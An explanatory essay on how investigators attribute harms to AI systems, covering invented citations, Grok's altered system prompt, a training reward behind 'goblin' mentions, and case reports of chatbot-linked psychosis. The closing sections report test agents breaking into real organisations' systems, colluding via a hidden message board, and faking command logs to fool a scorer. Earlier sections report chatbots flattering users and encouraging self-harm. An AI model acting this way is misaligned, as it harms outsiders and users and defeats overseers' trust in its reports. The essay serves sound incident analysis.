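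The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), summarised in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Lawyers in New York cited at least six judgments that did not exist. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. One lawyer gave the court screenshots of the ChatGPT conversation, so nobody had to infer which system was responsible. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose brief in a murder appeal contained invented witnesses. He said he had used ChatGPT to summarise the trial (Scarcella 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*).

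Without an admission or a transcript, an invented citation seldom shows which model wrote it. Charlotin's database often lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", and Social Science Space reports that no particular model was identified in most court incidents up to December 2025.

Sometimes it is unclear whether anyone used AI. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a brief with two fictitious citations. The lawyer could not explain them but denied using AI to write that section, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) found that a public tracker of AI incidents had still listed the case and named generative AI as the system involved. If a list counts every fictitious citation as an AI failure, it can't be evidence that AI causes fictitious citations, just as diagnosing asbestosis from a job in a shipyard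 can't show that shipyard work causes asbestosis.

Charlotin's database is stricter and normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. Because it deliberately leaves out other fake citations, it can't provide a background rate.

Untraceable citations in academic papers can identify AI as their cause. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) found no untraceable titles among the references in the 2021 proceedings of four supercomputing conferences, but 38 in the 2025 proceedings, spread over 13 of 353 papers. If both years had the same number of papers and the same risk, the chance of all 13 affected papers falling in 2025 would be about one in 8,000.

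*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found a higher background rate. It examined 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one invalid citation, compared with 1.61% in 2025. The formula that courts use for exposed patients, (*RR* − 1)/*RR*, attributes only about 45% of the 2025 papers with invalid citations to whatever had changed. The share due to AI is probably higher, because ChatGPT was already available for the last two years of the baseline period.

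People do cite works that don't exist. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) traced an article called "The art of writing a scientific article", which nearly 400 publications had cited. According to Gizmodo, the publisher Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. This citation identifies its own cause, which is a template rather than an AI.

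Some invented references look less like human errors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, describes one with a real title and the correct conference, but with the wrong authors, all prominent in the field, and a page number on which no paper begins. A tired person might misspell a name or copy the wrong page number, but would be unlikely to replace every author with a plausible name from the same field. The study verified three such references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

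Even then, the person who cites the work may not have used AI. Bienz and colleagues warn that invented references can get into databases such as Google Scholar, where other authors find and copy them.

### Leftover phrases and a nonsense term

Some authors paste a chatbot's answer into a paper without reading it. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) mentions retracted papers that contained the words "I am an AI language model". Unless a paper is quoting a chatbot, that phrase almost certainly came from pasted chatbot output. It doesn't show which chatbot was used, since several have used similar wording, or how much of the rest of the paper a person wrote.

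A web link can be more specific. Bienz and colleagues found a reference whose link ended in a tag naming chatgpt.com as the source, in a paper whose authors acknowledged using AI only for grammar. The tag identifies the product but not the model version. The cited work was real, so the tag shows only that someone probably got the link from ChatGPT, and they may well have read the work afterwards.

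The term "vegetative electron microscopy" is harder to interpret. It is meaningless, but in April 2025 Snoswell and colleagues counted 22 papers containing it. They trace it to two papers from the 1950s that were printed in columns. Digitisation software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The term then appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably for an unrelated reason. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique.

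Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the term by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced the error. They compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages.

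So if a model writes "vegetative electron microscopy", that is strong evidence that its training data contained the error. Finding the phrase in a paper is much weaker evidence that a model wrote the paper, because the two Iranian papers came out before ChatGPT existed and later authors could have copied the phrase from them. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes the phrase as a mark of paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale, and these may use AI, plagiarism or both. When the phrase appeared in a paper about cellulose made by bacteria, Elsevier at first defended it as short for electron microscopy of vegetative structures.

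### Repeated passages and strange tokens

Models can also reproduce long passages of their training data word for word. In 2023 researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it eventually began to output text from the web, including someone's contact details. Suppose a model that had never seen a passage could still guess each next word correctly half the time. Its chance of reproducing 50 words in a row would be about one in a quadrillion. (This doesn't apply to text that anyone could continue, such as a list of numbers.)

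A repeated passage shows that the model learned from the text in some form, but not necessarily that it saw an intact copy during training. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) built training examples from a short text, leaving out pieces at regular intervals. A model trained on these examples continued the text almost exactly as in the original.

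Rare tokens provide a different kind of clue. A token is a piece of text that a model handles as a unit, usually a word or part of a word. Developers choose the list of tokens from one collection of text and may then train the model on another. If a string is common in the first collection and nearly absent from the second, the model has a token it never learned to use. In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user, it answered "distribute".

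A gap in training would explain that nonsensical reply. The reply also narrows down which model produced it, because only models with the same list of tokens should have the same blind spot. Investigators can repeat the question as often as they like rather than wait for the failure to happen again.

| Mark | Did an AI system produce it? | Which model? | Which part of its training? |
|---|---|---|---|
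| Invented citation | Likely if every detail is plausible but wrong | No evidence | No evidence |
| "I am an AI language model" | Strong evidence for that passage | Weak evidence | No evidence |
| Link tagged chatgpt.com | Strong evidence for the link only | Product, but not version | No evidence |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Weak evidence, since people copy it | Weak evidence | Strong evidence of text with the error |
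| Long passage of existing text | Weak evidence, since people copy too | Weak evidence | Strong evidence if a model wrote it |
| Bizarre reply to a rare token | Already known | Models with the same token list | Strong evidence of a gap in the data |

### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025) reports that people had asked it about video games, baseball and the renaming of a streaming service. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one person wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary. The replies came from Grok's own account, so there was little doubt that Grok had produced them, but it was unclear why.

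A chatbot that answers many questions will sometimes write something odd, and users shared the strangest replies. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, therefore ran a better test. She posted her photo from a dog show, asked Grok "is this true?" and got an answer about South African farmers. Suppose Grok normally raised that subject in one of every 10,000 replies to unrelated questions, but in half of them if something had gone wrong. Golbeck's one test would then multiply the odds that something had gone wrong by 5,000. Someone else's screenshot would be much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many ordinary replies that person left out.

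South Africa was in the news that week because the first white South Africans had arrived in the United States under a new refugee programme. The news could explain why more people asked about the subject, but not why Grok raised it under a dog photo. Golbeck also noticed that the replies made nearly identical points, although chatbots usually vary their answers. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response. An instruction in the system prompt would have this effect, because the model receives it with every question.

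The timing fitted too. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company reversed the change. Platformer reports that the remarks stopped within a few hours, and *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that Grok seemed normal the next day.

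This was a dechallenge, and a more informative one than Anna's, because there is no known reason for a chatbot to stop bringing up South Africa overnight unless someone changes it. Outsiders still had to rely on xAI to tell them whether it had changed only the prompt or had also, say, switched to another version of the model.

xAI's explanation is credible as far as the prompt is concerned, because it accounts for the sudden start, the repetition and the quick end. Its statement that the change was "unauthorized" is a different matter. Grok would have behaved the same way if a manager had approved the instruction, and xAI did not disclose who made the change. It did begin to publish Grok's system prompts, so that outsiders could look for such instructions themselves.

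In July 2025, xAI described a more careful test after Grok had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". An update that brought back old instructions had been live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said its engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. They blamed three instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

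An ablation is a dechallenge in which everything else stays the same, and engineers can follow it with a rechallenge by putting the deleted line back. Restarting practolol put patients at risk, but engineers can try to trigger a chatbot's failure a thousand times on a private computer without hurting anyone. However, the statement doesn't report how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line, so readers can't judge how strong the result was.

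### Goblins and a training reward

Tracing a failure to a training reward is harder, because the reward is applied before anyone uses the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such investigation. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before, mostly in odd metaphors. A single answer that mentions a goblin can't show that a reward caused it, since people write about goblins too. Only someone who could count words across a huge number of conversations could see the increase.

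OpenAI found that goblin mentions in a later model, GPT-5.4, were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. This does not yet show that training was the cause, because the setting had its own system prompt asking for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games.

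OpenAI then compared answers to the same task from the training process, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with those words. Users' interests can't explain this, because the tasks were the same. During training, mentions of the creatures also became more common in answers produced without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in answers produced with it. OpenAI says the habit spread, partly because the company reused some of the model's answers as training examples.

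Goblin mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. Because the model had already been trained, this tested only the setting and its prompt, not the reward. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting and still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone found the cause, and that its training examples contained many goblins. This fits the explanation, but the obvious dechallenge still failed, for a reason OpenAI identified afterwards.

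The best test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without, and count how often each mentions goblins. OpenAI says it removed the reward and filtered the training data, but it gives no counts from a model trained afterwards. The comparison of scores is still good evidence that the reward contributed, and it is much more direct than anything investigators had on practolol's mechanism. Only OpenAI could collect that evidence. Outsiders can test one small part of its account, because the company published a command that removes the instruction against goblins from Codex, its programming tool.

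### When people get the blame

Teachers and editors often try to recognise AI writing by its style. Style is much weaker evidence than a leftover phrase, because chatbots learned theirs from people, who are now picking up habits from chatbots. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that academics said "delve" more often in recorded talks after ChatGPT appeared, though some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot had drafted.

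Software meant to detect AI text has the same difficulty. In January 2023 OpenAI released a detector that recognised 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 student essays come from a chatbot. The detector would flag 26 of those and 81 of the others, so about three-quarters of the accused students would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because it was not accurate enough. Even a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would lead to nine innocent students being accused in this example. Some groups are at greater risk. A Stanford team reported in 2023 that seven detectors had, on average, wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native speakers of English.

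That May, an instructor at a Texas university pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It answered yes for many of them, and the instructor threatened to fail the students. ChatGPT could not look up its conversations with other people, so its answers were worthless as evidence. At least one student proved her innocence with her document's editing history, which showed when she had written each part.

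## What can case reports show about chatbots harming their users?

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) described a man who had replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. His poisoning made headlines in August 2025. Nobody has the conversation, so the case lacks a record like the editing history that cleared the Texas student.

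The man was 60 and had no psychiatric history. He came to an emergency department because he believed a neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. He had read that table salt, which is sodium chloride, is bad for health, and was surprised to find advice only about eating less sodium. He decided to cut out chloride instead, and for three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide he had bought online.

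Bromide poisoning, or bromism, was common when many sedatives contained bromide, and may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century. It became rare after American regulators removed bromide from medicines, although Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) notes that some medicines and supplements can still cause it. The laboratory measured the man's bromide at 1,700 mg per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He was also short of vitamin B12 and took an antipsychotic while he recovered, which complicates the case, but with that much bromide in his body, there is little doubt that it made him ill.

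The evidence about ChatGPT is much weaker. The man said that after consulting it, he had read that bromide can replace chloride. Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the conversation, and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. It included bromide in its answer and noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Futurism's *Bro Moment* reports that journalists at 404 Media got a similar answer.

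These tests make the man's account believable, but they don't show what he read. The doctors don't report how many times they asked ChatGPT, and the question they describe did not mention food. Bromide is a sensible substitute for chloride in some chemical uses, and they thought the advice was probably meant for something like cleaning. Suppose ChatGPT names bromide in 90% of its answers to the general question, but in only 1% of its answers about diet. Whether he received dangerous dietary advice or an ordinary fact about chemistry would then depend mostly on his wording, which nobody knows.

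He might also have found bromide without ChatGPT. He had studied nutrition at college, and the idea of giving up chloride seems to have been his own. Still, hardly anyone puts sodium bromide on their food, so something unusual led him to it, and that could plausibly have been ChatGPT. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, the company pointed to its terms, which say its services are not for diagnosing or treating illness. That response addresses who is to blame but not whether ChatGPT suggested bromide.

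### Deaths expected without any effect

The most serious accusations against chatbots concern suicide and delusions, which were common long before chatbots existed. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million in October 2025. If they died by suicide at the average rate, the expected number of deaths would be

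800,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 72,000 a year

That is about 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. For a billion users it would be 90,000 a year. The estimate is crude because suicide rates vary with age and country, but it shows why recent chatbot conversations on a dead person's phone are not, by themselves, evidence that the chatbot contributed to the death.

A real effect could easily go unnoticed among so many deaths. If ChatGPT raised the number by 1%, it would cause 720 more deaths a year. Chance alone would move the total by only about 270, but nobody knows the expected number to within 1%. A benefit would be just as hard to see. Chatbots may have persuaded some people to seek help, but any deaths this prevented would not appear in case reports or lawsuits.

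### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate potential suicidal planning or intent. The two groups overlap somewhat. Among 800 million users, those shares would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

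These figures estimate how many users are in trouble, not how many ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI did not compare its users with people who don't use chatbots, or report whether the signs began before people started using ChatGPT heavily. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a group of 800 million people would typically include more than two million with that illness alone. All 560,000 could have been ill already, and some may have turned to ChatGPT because they were ill.

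The counts are also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives to find a useful share of such rare conversations. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of other users. It would then flag about 0.07% of all users, and about 43% of those flagged would be false positives.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to its model had cut undesirable answers in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. This estimate measures only what the chatbot writes, so it doesn't show whether fewer users became ill.

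### Patients whose chatbots agreed with them

A delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. It is a typical symptom of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. Journalists often use the term "AI psychosis", though *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that this is not an established diagnosis.

*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first detailed cases. A 26-year-old woman who had never been psychotic began using ChatGPT after 36 hours without sleep. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to know whether he had left an AI version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him. But as she pressed it through another sleepless night, it described "digital resurrection tools" and told her, "You're not crazy." A few hours later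 she was in a psychiatric hospital, and her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication.

Three months later, after she had gone back to ChatGPT, the psychosis returned. This looks like a rechallenge, but she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted a stimulant prescribed for attention-deficit disorder and lost sleep while travelling. Any of these other changes could explain the relapse. She was also using a newer model, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues thought the new delusions had developed largely without its encouragement. This is some evidence that she could become psychotic without a chatbot agreeing with her. However, they concluded from the earlier chat logs that ChatGPT had helped to form her first delusions.

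Other cases have similar rival explanations. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers. Her parents found thousands of messages going back three months. But when she arrived at hospital, she had a low fever and fluctuating confusion, and had not slept at all for a week, which could point to a physical illness affecting the brain. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

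Sleep loss makes these cases harder to interpret because it can bring on mania or psychosis, but people who are becoming manic also sleep less. If someone talks to a chatbot all night, the conversation might harm them by keeping them awake, even if the chatbot's answers are sensible. Or they might already have been awake because they were becoming manic.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who already had a diagnosis of psychosis when he began spending hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot repeatedly agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic. His doctors switched him to long-acting injections, and he agreed to use the chatbot less. He improved over about three months.

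That improvement is a poor dechallenge, because the injections alone could explain it. But the suspected harm is easier to investigate than a delusion, because doctors already know that antipsychotics don't work if patients don't take them. If a stored conversation showed that the chatbot's advice came before the first missed dose, and blood tests confirmed the missed doses, the only large uncertainty left would be whether he would have stopped anyway.

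Collecting more cases doesn't solve the problem of coincidence. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots. At a typical estimate of 25 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year, 800 million users would have about 200,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. The 300 documented cases are far too few to show more psychosis than expected, but they don't rule it out, since most patients have never heard of the project.

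### Searching hospital records

Two teams have searched health records for cases, so they did not have to rely on patients or journalists to report them. In Denmark, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose notes were compatible with harm from chatbots, including 11 with delusions and six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 appeared to be using chatbots in ways that might help them.

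Mentions of possible harm became more frequent over time. According to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, Østergaard attributed part of the increase to greater awareness among staff, but also thought many more cases had gone undetected. Both are probably true. Nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots, so the notes don't provide a reliable count or a comparison.

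Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and sorted them into three groups:

| What the notes described | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
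|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| AI as part of a delusion, with no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases in the top row, and to have brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

The share of first episodes may be high because people are especially vulnerable early in the illness, as Bergson and colleagues suggest, or because doctors ask more questions when a patient first becomes psychotic. The table can't show that chatbots worsen psychosis, because the researchers put patients in the top row only if the notes already described such worsening.

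Of the 28 cases, 24 came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. That period covers about 57% of the time studied, so we would expect about 16 cases if they were spread evenly. The excess fits the suspicion that GPT-4o contributed to harm, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were also growing, which could have raised the number of reported cases. Bergson and colleagues say their study design cannot establish causation.

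Their prevalence of 0.013% measures something different from OpenAI's 0.07%, so the convergence they report between the two means little. Theirs is the share of psychiatric patients with a documented case over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users with possible signs in a single week.

A better study would ask newly psychotic patients and similar healthy people about their chatbot use, much as Herbst's team asked mothers about DES. It would have to count only use before the first symptoms, because someone who is becoming psychotic may withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot instead.

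### What transcripts add

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. One of the 19 died by suicide. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with those of human readers about as well as the readers agreed with one another.

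More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, which means flattering people or telling them what they want to hear. In about 21%, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts in about a third of cases.

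These transcripts are much better evidence of what happened than the bromide patient's memory. They record the exact words and the dates, whereas the MMR paper got its dates wrong. They can also show who introduced an idea. The woman looking for her brother raised the idea herself, and ChatGPT elaborated on it.

But the sample can't show how often chatbots do this, or whether it made these people ill. Moore and colleagues found participants through a support group, journalists and a survey about harm, and left out logs with no sign of delusions. If chatbots also flatter healthy users in 80% of their messages, the flattery would not distinguish the people who became ill. The study lacks a comparison with equally long conversations from people who stayed well.

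*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used statistical models to study how the users and chatbots in these conversations influenced each other. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3%. A model in which influence ran both ways fitted the conversations significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot, which suggests that the chatbots weren't merely echoing their users. However, a chatbot's message can help predict the user's next one without having caused it, for example if both are continuing the same story. Every user in the sample had become delusional, so the model also can't show whether any would have stayed well without a chatbot.

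Even a complete transcript can't settle whether the chatbot caused a patient's delusion. Finding a chatbot's phrases in a delusion is a little like finding the drug triamterene in a kidney stone. The delusion or the stone may already have been forming when the phrases or the drug entered it. Researchers can send the same messages to another model and compare its replies, but they can't see what the patient would have done after reading them.

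### Experiments and a model

Controlled studies have tested parts of the suspected mechanism. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot behaved as it does by default, they became more confident but got no closer to the truth, much as if they had seen only evidence that supported their guesses. This is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot can strengthen a mistaken belief, but being wrong about a puzzle is very different from psychosis.

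Despite its title, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* shows only how chatbots could cause such spirals, because it uses a mathematical model instead of human subjects. It finds that forcing a sycophantic chatbot to state only facts would reduce false beliefs but not eliminate them. The chatbot could still mislead a user by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose a user suspects that a coin is biased to land heads 75% of the time, and ten flips produce five heads. Seeing all ten results would cut the odds that the coin is biased to about a quarter of what they were. But if the chatbot truthfully reports only the five heads, and the user doesn't realise it has left out the tails, the odds rise more than sevenfold.

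*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) also reports a randomised trial, run by OpenAI and MIT, that compared text with voice, and personal conversations with other tasks. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. All the participants used a chatbot, so the trial could compare kinds of use but could not compare using a chatbot with not using one.

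No trial of a practical size could measure how chatbots affect the rate of new psychosis. Among 1,000 people followed for a month, we would expect only about 0.02 cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, researchers would need to follow more than 90,000 people in each group for a year, and one group would have to give up chatbots.

This helps to explain why there is still little research. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, but only seven focused on delusions or psychosis.

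### The lawsuits

Families and states have gone to court without waiting for better studies. In November 2025, two advocacy groups filed seven suits in California on behalf of teenagers and adults, including claims of wrongful death and assisted suicide. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

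On 14 October 2026 Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, as Florida had done in June. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the eight states' allegation that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it. The states say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, coached people to harm themselves and helped them plan violent attacks.

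Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are suing under consumer-protection laws. They accuse OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks, and they seek penalties, damages and changes to the product. Such a claim depends largely on what the company knew and what it told the public. A family suing over a death, by contrast, normally has to prove specific causation, meaning that the chatbot caused that particular death. A transcript full of encouragement may not prove this unless the encouragement more than doubled the risk.

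OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It said it would keep working with experts on more safeguards and with states on industry-wide rules. Those protections are little evidence of what earlier versions did to the people named in the suits. OpenAI's stored conversations could provide better evidence, especially if independent researchers could link them to medical records with users' consent.

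## What can a single incident with an AI agent establish?

When an AI agent causes harm, its transcript can contain the harmful act itself, such as a command that deleted a customer's account. An agent is a language model connected to software that runs the commands it writes. The model reads the result of each command and then writes the next, sometimes for days without a person watching. A stored chatbot conversation, by contrast, can't show whether someone would have become delusional without the chatbot, because the illness develops outside the conversation.

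In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both incidents led to unusually detailed investigations.

### Four break-ins and a message board

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests them by having them break into a practice computer and retrieve a secret piece of text. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in which a model had entered real organisations' systems. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth. In all four, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

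Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a broken exercise, but another configuration error prevented it from doing so, and it then broke into someone else's machine.

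The other company was OpenAI, and its incident was far larger. It was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit software flaws, and each agent was supposed to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

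### What the logs settle

The evidence that these agents were responsible is about as direct as a kidney stone made of the suspected drug. The transcripts contain the agents' commands, so nobody had to infer responsibility from the timing. The organisations they entered can also have their own records. For example, Hugging Face says it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access then. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, although the transcripts have gaps and record only a little over 90% of it.

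Anthropic could also search for cases that nobody had reported. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents but no others as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful estimate of the risk. In most of those transcripts the model probably had no way to reach a stranger's computer and no reason to try, so counting them is like counting people who never took the drug.

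A log is good evidence only if the agent can't change it. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 OpenAI transcripts contained faked results, in which the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, though they acknowledged that they might have missed better fakes. The agents' reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool the program that would score them because they thought it would read their transcripts, but OpenAI had not set it up to do so.

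### Why did the agents do it?

In July Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models often wrote this in their reasoning. In September Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's statements alone.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. In the incident transcript, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. So the model could recognise such evidence, but its reasoning explained it away or ignored it. Its assumption that everything was simulated may have distorted how it read new evidence, or may have been a convenient reason to continue. Anthropic found some signs of unstated doubt in the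 model's internal activity but considered them inconclusive.

Wijk and colleagues relied more heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Many had both motives, which the team found hard to separate. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the agents' reasons, and the team did not have time to check its work in detail. The same model was running about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the team said it could not rule out that the model had misled them.

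The agents' understanding of the attack is clearer. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the team saw no agent conclude that it was an intended part of the test.

### Running the same agent again

Investigators can test a suspected motive by changing something and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, which describes several investigations of misbehaving models, calls this by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis about motive, but warns that it can be hard to tell what a change has really altered.

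Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. In about 11% of reruns with the original evidence, the model reasoned that the target might be real. Stronger evidence that it was real raised this to 88%, but the model took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns with either set of evidence. If it had attacked only because it thought the target was fake, this doubt should have made attacks less common. An explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the software by its original route, but in 22% of reruns it still looked for a simulated place to upload it.

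Like the tests of Grok's instructions, this is a form of rechallenge that investigators can repeat as often as they like. Each rerun starts from the same point, whereas a patient who has reacted to a drug once may be more sensitive the second time.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a single run doesn't show what it usually does. In its incident, the research model recognised a real company and stopped. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes a statement in which Anthropic called stopping in this way "the behavior we most want to see", but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. The warning was justified, because when Anthropic reran the model from that point in the incident for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions,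 it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued for much longer.

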